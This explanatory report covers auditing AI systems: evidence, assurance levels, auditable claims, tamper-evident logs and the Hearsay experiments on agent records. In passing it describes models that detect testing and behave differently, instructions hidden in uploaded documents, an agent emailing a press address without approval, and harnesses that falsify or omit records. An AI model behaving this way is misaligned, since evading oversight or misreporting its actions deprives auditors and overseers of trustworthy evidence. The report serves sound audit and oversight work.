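# Auditability of AI decisions: what documents, logs and samples can show

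## What does an audit of an AI system check, and what counts as evidence?

An audit of an AI system is a systematic check of claims about the system against evidence, done by someone other than the people who built or run it. The system may be a tool that ranks job applicants or screens loan applications, a general-purpose language model, or an agent, which is a model that takes actions through software, such as sending emails, querying databases or issuing payments. Companies make claims about these systems in contracts, public statements and filings, for example that a hiring tool treats men and women alike or that a person approves every payment. An auditor collects the records and test results relevant to such a claim and reports whether the evidence supports the claim.

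AI auditing draws on two older practices, the audit study and the financial audit. Social scientists used audit studies from the 1960s onward to check whether American employers and lenders obeyed new civil rights laws. In Penn Engineering's interview *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa connects AI auditing to these studies and to an early case in aviation. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept going missing from search results in SABRE, the booking system American Airlines ran for travel agents. They compiled evidence of this, and the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias". In a financial audit, the company must give the auditor access to its books. Metaxa notes that AI auditors seldom have that right and typically work from the outside without the company's consent.

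Researchers still disagree about what "audit" means. Metaxa describes an AI audit as a way to study a system without direct access to its internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers the companies with the most capable models, includes deep access to non-public information in its definition. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and prefers "assurance" for work that also covers an organisation's processes, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. Under all these definitions, the auditor compares what someone has said the system should do with what can be established about it. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a recent MIT Press book that describes the object of an audit as a system's "core claims, expectations, or standards".

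Auditability is the degree to which an auditor can check claims about a system from evidence the auditor can obtain. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes it from transparency (how much information about a system is available) and explainability (how well people can understand its workings). A neural network that nobody can explain may still be auditable for some purposes if its operator kept a full record of its inputs and outputs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats auditability as a precondition of accountability, since without trustworthy evidence nobody can determine whether an agent complied with policy or who should answer for a breach. But auditability does not guarantee accountability. Diakopoulos stresses that regulators, courts or citizens still have to act on the information an audit produces.

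### Evaluation and monitoring

Evaluation and monitoring produce material that auditors use, but neither is an audit. An evaluation measures a model. Suppose a developer runs a model on 1,000 old loan files and finds that it agrees with experienced loan officers on 910. The figure may be useful, but an auditor can't check a claim against it until somebody states how often the model was supposed to agree with the officers, and on which files. Brundage and colleagues mark this difference by using "verification" only for confirming that a specific claim is true.

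*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, defines monitoring as any measurement of a system, continuous or not, after it has gone into at least partial operation. The report gives several reasons why testing before release cannot replace monitoring. Test environments are more controlled than real use, the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions, and some models have detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

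A team that evaluates or monitors its own system is not auditing it, however careful the work. Diakopoulos suggests calling such a check an "evaluation" or "assurance exercise" instead.

### Auditors, providers, deployers and access

Internal auditors can meet the definition. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit inside the organisation that reports directly to the board, which gives it some independence from the managers whose work it examines. Such units are standard in listed companies and financial firms. Their great advantage is access to internal information, but Verma and colleagues observe that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent and rarely see the results. An external auditor comes from another organisation and is more independent, but often has access to much less information.

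A fictional lender receives 200,000 loan applications a year and screens them with a language model that it buys from another company. The provider is the company that makes and serves the model. The lender is the deployer, which uses the model to make or support decisions. Together they determine the system's configuration, which is everything that fixes its behaviour at one time: the model version, the prompt (the standing instructions the lender wrote), the attached tools and data sources, and the settings. Neither party holds all the evidence, since the provider knows how it trained the model and the lender knows what happened to the applicants.

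Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company can be fully credible only if someone has also audited the frontier model the company uses. That seems right for claims about what the model can do. It is less obviously right for a claim about last year's loan decisions, because an auditor can compare those decisions with the lending policy without knowing how the provider trained the model.

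Auditors can have different depths of access to a system. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read the outputs. White-box access also lets them examine internals such as the source code and the model's parameters (the numbers set during training). Diakopoulos adds "outside-the-box" access to context such as the training data, and argues that the depth of access should match the claim being checked. An auditor testing whether further training would remove a model's safeguards needs the parameters. The lender's auditor mostly needs records, because even unlimited access to the model shows only what it can do today, not what the system did when it turned down an applicant in March.

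The available evidence also depends on the stage of a system's life. Before release, there are test results and development documents, but the system has not yet made any real decisions. During use, the system records its inputs, outputs and actions in a decision log. If anyone changes the system, older test results may no longer apply to it. After the provider retires the system, there may be no model left to test, only records.

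### Evidence, and the two ways to test a control

Accountants worked out a vocabulary for evidence long before AI. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the main international standard for checking things other than past financial accounts. It defines evidence as the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence and appropriateness to its quality. The distinction is useful for AI, where large quantities of evidence are easy to produce. Ten million log entries do not support a claim about human approval if none of them records an approval.

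The quality of evidence depends on how the auditor obtains it. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing internal controls at listed companies, ranks four methods from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the procedure. Asking staff is never enough on its own to show that a control is effective.

A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch errors. Suppose the lender requires a loan officer to review every application that the model wants to decline. Under PCAOB standards, the auditor tests both the design and the operation of this review. To test the design, the auditor asks whether the review would catch wrongful declines if competent people performed it as prescribed. The design fails if the officer sees only the model's summary of the application, because the officer would have no way to notice an error in the summary.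 To test the operation, the auditor finds out whether officers performed the review as designed and had the authority and competence to do it. Even a well-designed review fails this test if officers approve forty declines a minute, which is too fast to read the applications. Documents and a walk through the process can settle much of the design question, but evidence about operation has to come from the period when the control was supposed to be working. Gomez and colleagues apply the same two tests to controls at AI companies, such as classifiers meant to block dangerous outputs.

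### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors also aim for different levels of assurance, and the IAASB recognises two. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion. The auditor must obtain evidence that controls operated effectively when expecting to rely on them, or when other tests alone cannot supply enough evidence. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports whether anything found suggests a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to the reader.

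ICAEW's *limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, from the English chartered accountants' institute, explains how the auditor's wording differs between the two. For reasonable assurance, the auditor writes that in their opinion the statement is reasonably stated. For limited assurance, the auditor writes that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate that it is materially wrong. Limited assurance can rest on fewer tests and smaller samples, though a hurried reader may take the two conclusions as equivalent. The assurance it gives also varies so widely that ICAEW asks auditors to describe the work they did in plain English. Neither kind eliminates the risk of a wrong conclusion.

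The assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in a finding, whether it is favorable or not. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could in principle reach high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. They propose their own four-level scale for frontier AI companies, on which audits at the lower two levels can detect honest errors but are less likely to detect deliberate deception.

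### The auditable claim

All of this presupposes a claim precise enough to check, and many claims about AI are not. IAASB has auditors confirm certain preconditions before they accept a job, among them that the criteria are suitable (relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable) and that they expect to be able to obtain the evidence. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts these preconditions to AI. A claim is auditable when four elements are in place before the check begins:

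- the policy the system is supposed to follow, and which version of it
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, obtainable from named writers
- the decision rule that leads from those records to a verdict

An auditor cannot test the claim "Our system is safe." It names no policy to compare the company's logs with, so no particular action would contradict it. It specifies no period or list of actions, so a defender can dismiss any bad incident as out of scope. It also doesn't identify which records would count for or against it.

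Zhao gives the example of a firm that uses an agent to email documents and states that "a person approves every external email". The rewritten claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Version 3 of a named policy requires each of these emails to fall within a grant, which is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment and that a signed-in person approved before the email was sent. The relevant records are the agent's log, the log of the server that issues grants, and the mail gateway's delivery log.

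The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the required records establish that an authenticated action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action followed the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

The third verdict applies when gaps in the evidence prevent an auditor from establishing either a violation or compliance. For one email in the example, the agent's log contains no grant, and a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that hour. Perhaps nobody approved the email, or perhaps somebody did and the proof is gone. Zhao argues that reporting a violation here would be an error, although the lost log is itself a finding. Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is also undecidable if the log format lacks a single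 field the rule depends on, no matter how many events the log contains. For example, if the lender's decision log omits the ground for each decline, nobody can use it to check a policy about grounds.

Contradicting a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. In the example, another email went to a press address. The agent's log and the gateway's log both record it, and the grant server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, shows no permission for it. That one email contradicts the claim about all of March, even if half the month's other records are missing. Now suppose the agent's log shows only two emails for the month, both approved. The log would look the same if the agent had also sent a third email without approval and left it out. An auditor who reads only that log therefore can't conclude that the claim is supported. That conclusion requires a record that would have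 shown the third email, so it matters who writes the records. PCAOB similarly notes that an auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is not operating effectively than to conclude that it is.

The evidence for the single exception must be strong, however. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the record that should contain the approval must be complete, or its absence there doesn't prove a violation. Zhao built the email case for teaching and has not tried the method on real systems, so its value so far is in its logic. The method also leaves out sampling and materiality, both of which the lender needs.

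### From "fair" to something an auditor can check

The fictional lender announces that its system treats applicants fairly. Readers could take this to mean that the same lending rules decide every case, that men and women have similar approval rates, or that changing an applicant's name would never change the result. A system can satisfy one of these and fail another, so the lender has to choose which it means. It chooses the first and records it as policy F-2.

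The lender claims that the failure rate under F-2 is no higher than a ceiling of 1%. The failure rate is the share of decisions in the population that break the policy, and the population is all the decisions about which the audit draws a conclusion. The lender does not claim that every decision complied, because a single wrong decision among 200,000 would contradict that, and a language model reading payslips and bank statements will surely make one. The PCAOB's standard for accountants likewise allows a control to count as effective despite some deviations. Setting the ceiling at 1% is a choice about people as well as statistics, since it tolerates up to 2,000 wrong decisions a year.

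| Element | The lender's entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | F-2, version 1: the system declines an application if the documents in the file establish a listed ground (too little income, too much existing debt, a poor repayment history) and otherwise passes it to a loan officer |
| Decisions and period | All 200,000 screening decisions from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, under one named configuration |
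| Records and writers | Application files (applicants and the lender's intake desk); decision log with the ground for each decline (the screening system); record of outcome letters (an outside mailing firm) |
| Decision rule | Supported if the evidence puts the failure rate at 1% or less, contradicted if it puts the rate above 1%, at a confidence level and sample size fixed in advance; undecidable otherwise |
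| Out of reach | Whether anything besides the listed grounds swayed the model; whether the grounds themselves weigh more heavily on some groups |

The asymmetry remains under the ceiling, but one wrongful decline no longer disproves the claim, and the auditor can examine a sample instead of every file. The completeness of the decision log matters as much as before. If 5,000 declined applications never reached the log, no sample from it could include them, and they alone could amount to a failure rate of 2.5%. The auditor needs the mailing firm's record of letters to check for such a gap.

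The lender's claim is now more precise but much narrower than its announcement, and a clean result would not show whether women or ethnic minorities are worse off under F-2. Narrowing a claim in this way can mislead. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, uses the term "audit washing" for audits that lend credibility to an inadequate system. It also cites research on New York City's law on hiring tools, under which an audit can meet every legal requirement and still assess bias incompletely. Zhao advises operators to keep the completed worksheet with the public claim. An applicant who reads that the system is fair could then look up which policy, which year and which 1% the lender means.

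## What can documents from each stage of development prove?

The lender's auditor starts with documents because they already exist and are the only way to answer some questions about last year. People and software produce records whenever they collect data, train a model, test it, approve its release, deal with an incident or retire it. Each record is good evidence of what someone intended or reported at the time, but weaker evidence of what happened. A test report, for instance, shows that someone reported a result, but an auditor who wants to rely on that result has to check the report.

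Gomez and colleagues list the evidence that an internal auditor would need in each phase for reasonable assurance about a frontier AI company, and give an example test for each record. Many developers keep far less of this evidence. Verma and colleagues describe a fast-moving industry in which developers work on several projects at once and regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

### The records at each stage

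Lineage records give the origin of the training data, its chain of custody and the changes made at each step. Filtering logs list the rules that developers applied and how much material each rule removed. An auditor can use these documents to determine whether a training run included a dataset that the provider had promised to exclude. They don't show that the filters caught everything, because a log of removed items contains nothing about the items that got through. The auditor has to search the remaining data to check for those. Gomez and colleagues also propose tracing a worrying output back through the pipeline to its source. This is much harder for a language model than for a small model trained on structured records, because a language model's answer rarely comes from a single identifiable document.

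During training, developers keep the code, the configuration files and a history of changes to both. The Australian government's AI technical standard, in *Statement 4*, suggests that agencies also record who modified a system, under what authority and why. Earlier test results apply to the model in use only if it is the one that the evaluators tested. If the developers also saved copies of the model, the auditor can check this by comparing cryptographic hashes of the two files, which are short fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes. The code and its history can show how the model was trained, but only testing can establish how it treats applicants.

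Before release, evaluators run tests, and red-teamers try to make the system misbehave. Companies often publish a summary and keep the raw results private. Suppose the lender's provider reports that its model ignored 98% of the instructions that red-teamers hid in uploaded documents. This matters to the lender because an applicant could hide an instruction in a bank statement. The raw results might show 500 attempts, 450 of them with nearly the same wording. Auditors can use these results to see what the red-teamers tried, how the model responded and whether the summary is fair, but not to prove that an untried attack would fail. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to see the unredacted reports and to check whether developers fixed the root cause of each successful attack or only blocked the particular prompts.

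A release approval records who allowed which version to go live, for what use and on what conditions. At many companies this information is scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes putting approvals, and any waivers of normal controls, in the same chronological record as the technical events. An approval can show whether someone with authority signed off before launch, but not whether they read the test report or whether the system deserved approval. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for occasions when a company's safety framework stopped or changed a release, and for releases that went ahead despite unresolved concerns in the board minutes. If the framework never stopped or changed a release, every release may have been safe, or the framework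 may have no force, and the auditor would need other evidence to tell which.

Incident reports document known failures and their causes, and can establish when the company learned of a problem and what it did next. They don't show reliably how often the system fails, because they cover only failures someone noticed and reported. An applicant who doesn't know that the model misread a payslip will not complain about it. The underlying data may also have been deleted. In a sample finding that Gomez and colleagues wrote as an illustration, a company had purged key data under its standard retention schedule before anyone investigated.

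Their table has no row for retirement. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard from NIST, includes a default template with fields for the date on which the provider stops supporting a model and for its decommissioning procedures, which may cover data deletion, notices to those affected and plans for dependent systems. A retirement date can reveal that a decision was attributed to the wrong model. If the lender's records attribute an April decision to a model that the provider switched off in February, one of the two records is wrong. But the date doesn't help establish what output the retired model would have given for a disputed application.

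### How an auditor tests a document

The most convincing check is usually to repeat the work. If a report records that the system handled 940 of 1,000 test files correctly, the auditor runs the same files through the same configuration and compares the results file by file. Small differences are normal with a language model, but a drop to 850 would need explaining. To repeat a test, the auditor needs the test files, the configuration and a model that still runs. Repeating it confirms only the result, which will be just as misleading the second time if the test was badly designed.

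Where repetition is impossible or too expensive, the auditor can check a sample of entries against their sources. Tracing entries from the report back to the original application files will reveal invented or altered test cases. To find omissions, such as fifty awkward applications that a tester dropped before calculating the score, the auditor needs to select files from the archive and check that each one appears in the report.

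Comparing dates takes little effort. An approval should come after the test report it cites, and the test should come after the last change to the system. Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail so that a reviewer can see whether a change went live before or after its approval. If a dozen reports all have the same creation date, a week before the auditor arrived, the auditor should also ask why.

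Auditors can hardly do without questioning staff, although accountants rank it as the weakest method of gathering evidence. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose mortgage assistant recommended an unsuitable product to a customer. With good records, the bank could find out which model version, prompt and approvals were in force that day. It would still have to interview staff and analyse logs to learn why the customer got that advice, because a sequence of events does not establish a cause. Staff may also know about spreadsheets and informal agreements that are not in the official file.

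### Following one decision back

Suppose the auditor picks one decline from the lender's decision log and follows it backwards through the documents. The entries below are invented.

| Record | Holder | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log entry, 12 March 2026 | Lender | Declined for too much existing debt, under the configuration that went live on 1 October 2025 |
| Configuration record | Lender | Model version, settings, document reader, version 14 of the prompt |
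| Release approval, 24 September 2025 | Lender | The credit risk committee approved this configuration and cited the test report |
| Test report, 15 September 2025 | Lender | Results on 1,000 old applications, with version 13 of the prompt |
| Test data | Lender | The 1,000 application files and the loan officers' original decisions |
| Model file | Provider | **Trail stops:** a version name, but no file to hash |
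| Provider's tests and red-team results | Provider | **Trail stops:** a published summary |
| Training data, filtering logs and code | Provider | **Trail stops:** a general description |

According to the lender's change history, an employee edited the prompt on 19 September to clarify how the model should count debts that an applicant shares with a spouse, so the committee approved a prompt that nobody had tested. If the declined applicant had a joint mortgage, the test report is no evidence that the system handles such cases properly. The auditor can run the 1,000 files again with version 14 and ask the committee whether it knew about the edit. Somebody would still have to compare the applicant's file with policy F-2 to judge whether the decline was wrong.

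The break at the provider is tolerable for F-2, but it would be serious for a claim that the model has not learned to treat certain surnames or postcodes as signs of risk. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for companies that won't share raw records. The provider issues a signed pointer to an entry in its own log, along with a few harmless details, such as the model version and the hashes of relevant files. The auditor could then confirm that a particular test report belongs to the version the lender used, but not whether the test was any good. If the report later came out in a dispute, the hash would show whether anyone had altered it.

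### Missing records in an open system: the Moodle case

An outsider may have full access to a system's code and still lack the records needed for an audit. Moodle, a widely used learning platform, is open source and includes a feature that predicts which students will drop out of a course. Moodle supplies the model untrained, and each site that installs it trains it on its own data. In *Audits for Trust* (2025), Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck examined whether an auditor could check the claims made about this feature in version 4.3. They did not measure how well it predicts.

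Their framework has three parts: verifiable claims, evidence (documentation, logs, or raw sources such as code and data), and a means of validation, such as an interface for running tests. They gathered seven claims from Moodle's documentation and related literature, and concluded that an auditor could effectively check only three of them.

The documentation was enough to check two of those three claims, and it counted against Moodle on both. Moodle states in its principles that users should always know when AI is in use, but the screenshots show predictions without any explicit notice that an AI produced them. Moodle also promises that stakeholders can decide which AI components to use. Administrators can switch the feature off, but students apparently cannot opt out. Checking the third claim, compliance with EU data protection law, requires analyzing the source code.

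The other four claims are that the feature's predictions are good enough for real use, that its two measures of student engagement are valid, that it reduces dropout, and that it serves students equally well regardless of location or income. Fernsel and colleagues found no documented studies of the feature's effect on dropout and no information on whether the developers' test data were representative.

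To repeat the developers' accuracy test, an auditor would need test data. Moodle's test data are not public, and an auditor can't realistically fabricate them because the model needs meaningful, connected course records. Moodle has an evaluation mode that trains a temporary model on some of a platform's finished courses and tests it on the rest. But this mode returns summary scores and discards the individual predictions, so the auditor can't see which students the model got wrong or compare groups. The documentation also omits some training settings that appear only in the source code, where an earlier analysis found an undocumented 500 MB limit on training data.

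In this case, the documents were adequate for checking claims about the feature's design but nearly useless for checking claims about its performance. Moodle is more open than most commercial products, so an auditor of a closed system should probably expect to find less. Fernsel and colleagues recommend that developers save predictions and add an "auditor" role with its own access.

### What companies have to document

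The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep many of these records. Article 11 requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and credit assessment. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and enable authorities to check this. Under Article 18, the provider must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Article 12 also requires event logging.

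*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the stand-alone high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The National Law Review names credit assessment among these uses. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation also lets smaller companies provide the documentation in a simplified form. If a private company's system is already in use on the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the fictional lender operates in the EU, it could in principle run its present system for years without having to compile this documentation.

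If the duties apply, they would be directly relevant to the break in the lender's trail. The Act would probably treat the lender as the provider of the screening system, since the lender built the system around a bought model and put it into use. The European Union's amended Article 25 requires a written agreement between such a company and its model supplier. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply with the Act, and a breach can lead to a fine. If someone else turns a company's existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original company must provide similar help, including documentation and known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not use the system in this way. A supplier could therefore avoid that duty by adding a sentence to its terms of use. Even a generous agreement gives the information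 to the lender and might not give the auditor access to it.

Suppliers of general-purpose models have their own duties, which already apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the new regulation did not defer them. Many frontier developers have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Gomez and colleagues explain that the code requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing whether their management of systemic risk is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but the European Union states that following one creates no presumption of conformity with the law.

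NIST's draft AI 300-1, published in July 2026, is voluntary and covers documents intended for the public. Amironesei and Dunietz provide one template for datasets and one for models. The basic version of the model template requires only enough information to identify the model. Evaluation results are optional, so a company can conform to it without reporting any tests. The more detailed default version recommends evaluation results but leaves the change log optional. The draft advises organisations to expect that their internal documentation will often be more thorough than what they publish.

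The draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes the filters that many providers run on a model's output. NIST left whole systems to future work because it considers documentation practices for them less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on systems when it commented on an earlier outline, according to the CADE Project's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026 for a revision that may be final. A provider could follow the current draft fully without documenting the lender's document reader or the lender's prompt, where the auditor found the untested change.

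## Can the logs of a running system be trusted?

The auditor needs the decision log to check whether the lender's system treated a particular applicant correctly, because development documents can't show this. In most systems, the software that makes the decisions also writes the log, so before relying on it the auditor has to find out who could have changed an entry and whether any decisions are missing.

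### What a useful entry contains

Ojewale and colleagues propose a common format in which every entry has a time, an actor, an event type, and identifiers for the model and the deployment. For agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, ask developers to log more. Their list includes inputs, calls to tools with their parameters, outputs, outcomes, and traces of the model's reasoning, such as plans it rejected. An entry in the lender's log might look like this:

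| Field | Entry for one decline on 12 March 2026 (invented) | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Application 118204 | Find the same case in other records |
| Input | Hashes of six uploaded documents and a pointer to the file | Confirm that the file still holds the documents the system read |
| Retrieved material | Extract from a debt register, fetched at 10:14 | See what the model knew beyond the applicant's own papers |
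| Configuration | The one live since 1 October 2025, with prompt version 14 | Connect the decision to approvals and tests |
| Output | Decline, too much existing debt | Compare the ground with policy F-2 |
| Action and its arguments | Order for a decline letter, with recipient and stated ground | Compare the order with the letter the applicant received |
| Human approval | None required | Rule out a forgotten approval, which an empty field would not |

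Designers easily overlook an action's arguments, the details that determine its effect. Zhao examined a draft internet standard for the identities and permissions of agents. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested, but not arguments such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields would show that an agent sent an email, but not to whom.

A shared application number lets the auditor match log entries to records from elsewhere. Without one, the auditor has to match them by time and content, which gets difficult when the lender rejects two applicants named Schmidt on the same morning.

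### How hash chains and signatures expose later edits

Engineers can make later edits visible with a hash chain. The software calculates each entry's hash from the text of that entry joined to the hash of the entry before it:

H(n) = SHA-256(entry n, H(n−1))

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses a fixed starting value instead. To verify the log, the auditor recalculates every hash from the beginning. Ojewale and colleagues' demonstration software does this automatically and reports the position of the first mismatch.

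Suppose a log has ten entries and an employee changes the fourth from "decline" to "pass". The recalculated hash of entry 4 no longer matches the stored one. If the employee replaces the stored hash as well, entry 5 fails the check, because its hash was calculated from the old one. The employee has to recalculate every hash from entry 4 to entry 10. This is easy for someone who controls the whole log, and the rewritten chain will pass the check. The chain protects against tampering by the log's owner only if an outsider holds a checkpoint, which is a copy of a recent hash. If the lender had sent the tenth hash to the auditor on the evening it was created, the auditor could see that the rewritten chain ends in a different hash.

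Digital signatures restrict who can write valid entries. The system signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who edits the log without the private key can't sign the altered entries, but the lender can, because it has the key. The auditor should obtain the public key from a source other than the log, since a forger could supply a forged log with a matching public key.

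Without a checkpoint, replaying the chain can't show whether someone has deleted the latest entries, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying it confirms that nobody has truncated the log. If someone deletes the last three of ten entries, the remaining seven still verify.

Even a checkpoint cannot reveal an event that the system never logged. Suppose the system screens applications 101 to 104 but writes no entry for 103. The chain links the other three entries, the signatures are valid, and any checkpoint matches. The missing number reveals the omission only because the intake desk assigned the numbers. If the screening system had numbered its own entries, they would run 1, 2, 3 without a gap.

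### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao follows the claim about the document agent's March emails through five states of evidence. Each email needed a grant that a person had approved beforehand. The mail gateway logs deliveries and calculates its own hash of every attachment.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the configuration: the agent may email any domain, and an approval step is switched on | March claim undecidable |
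| B | Three logs agree on one email's recipient and attachment, and the grant server logged a person's approval before delivery | This email complied; the March claim still needs every other email matched |
| C | The agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window for an email to a press address; the gateway delivered it; the complete grant log has no matching grant | Violation; March claim contradicted |
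| D | The agent's entry names no grant and lacks the shared identifier; a storage migration destroyed the grant server's log for that hour | This email undecidable |
| E | The agent's log is signed, hash-chained and verifies, with three emails in it; the gateway's log has four | The fourth email undecidable |

The configuration in state A shows what the agent could do, but it contains no emails. A vendor who demonstrates an approval screen offers the same kind of evidence.

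In State C, the agent's own interface wrote the record of the "confirm" click. The record shows only that the interface registered a confirmation under a user's account. The policy requires a grant from the server, so the record doesn't satisfy it, though this may seem harsh on the firm. The verdict doesn't settle whether the user wanted to send the email or who is legally responsible.

In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. The gateway recorded only the account, so the auditor can't attribute the email to the agent or call it the agent's violation. To fix this, Zhao proposes that the gateway record which program sent each message. The auditor also can't fully trust the three logged entries, because no outsider holds a checkpoint for the chain.

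### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Zhao draws three conditions from the case and proves that, where the assumptions hold, an auditor can't soundly find a claim supported without them. Each proof compares two possible histories of March that leave the auditor with identical records. Every email complied with the policy in the first history, but one didn't in the second. In the proofs for coverage and completeness, the noncompliant email is an extra one that the agent sent without a grant and didn't log. In the proof for approval, the same email appears in both histories, but nobody approved it in the second. Any rule that uses only the auditor's records must return the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

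To detect unlogged actions, the auditor needs an independent record, such as the log of a gateway that every external email must pass through. The auditor compares this record with the agent's log to find actions that the agent's log omits and entries that match no real action. The gateway records only what passes through it, so its log would not show a file that the agent uploaded to a website.

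An independent record has to show that a person approved the action's specific arguments, such as an email's recipient and attachment. A general approval to send emails is not enough. Zhao accepts one approval for a batch of listed documents, partly because people who must confirm every action separately may start approving without looking. Neither batch approval nor separate approval shows what the person understood.

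Zhao uses "integrity" to mean that nobody has changed the entries, which signatures and chains can help establish. They can't establish that the log is complete, so completeness needs a separate test. The draft European logging standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, however, defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". An auditor who reads that a vendor guarantees the integrity of its logs should ask which meaning the vendor intends.

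The proofs assume that independent writers are accurate and that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents them. The second assumption is favorable to the audited party, and an experiment on coding agents was run without it.

### The Hearsay experiments

A harness is the software that runs an agent. It passes messages to the model, calls tools on the model's behalf, and usually writes the record of what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who was not present can check such a record. They ran up to five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, with models from three companies.

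A survey of sixteen agent frameworks found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three keep an append-only log, but the framework itself writes it, and the other thirteen have no such log. A language model made these judgements from the source code, citing file and line, and a model from another company also found no record that an outsider could check independently. Human annotators re-judged a sample of other properties in the survey but not this one, so the finding rests on two models' reading of the code.

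The researchers then added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and made aider falsify its record during the run. Aider left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain still verified in all 28 runs, because it protected the entries only from the moment aider wrote them, and they were already false by then.

Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran exactly as released, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and a similar fault, the records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, even though they looked orderly and every entry in them was true.

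To test whether a careful reader could notice a change, the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records and asked models and people whether each copy was genuine. They also compared records with a ledger, a separate log that their test environment kept outside the harness.

| Method | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
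| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |
| Comparison with the ledger, on later runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by also flagging two in five genuine records as untrustworthy. Claude did best overall but still missed about half of the alterations. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model couldn't tell the altered copy from the original when shown both, so readers would probably catch clumsier forgeries more often. Newer models might also do better. But a reader with only the record has nothing to compare it with, and a well-made omission may leave no trace in what remains. The models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, and an auditor could easily mistake this skill for an ability to check the record.

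The ledger is a second writer, a party or component outside the audited system that keeps its own record of the same events. It logged all traffic between harness and model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. One check looked for omissions, which are items in the ledger that the record lacked. The other looked for invented or changed items, which are in the record but not in the ledger. In an earlier test on 115 altered records, the two checks found 109 alterations. However, with the exceptions the researchers had specified beforehand, they also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because of tool output that never went back to the model. The researchers added exceptions for this and settled all the rules before the 84 new runs in the table. The zero in the table is for the check for invented or changed items. The check for omissions flagged 15 of the same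 84 records, and all its findings were tool calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped.

Dai and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method, using a model with access to the rules. All 65 of its attempts to get newly written text past the checks failed, but all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. A one-line fix closed this gap but caused false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness. In another test, the harness sent the model a false report that a failed software test had passed, and wrote the same false result in the record. The ledger's copy of the model traffic also contained the false result. Only the ledger's separate log of processes showed the failure, which it did in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

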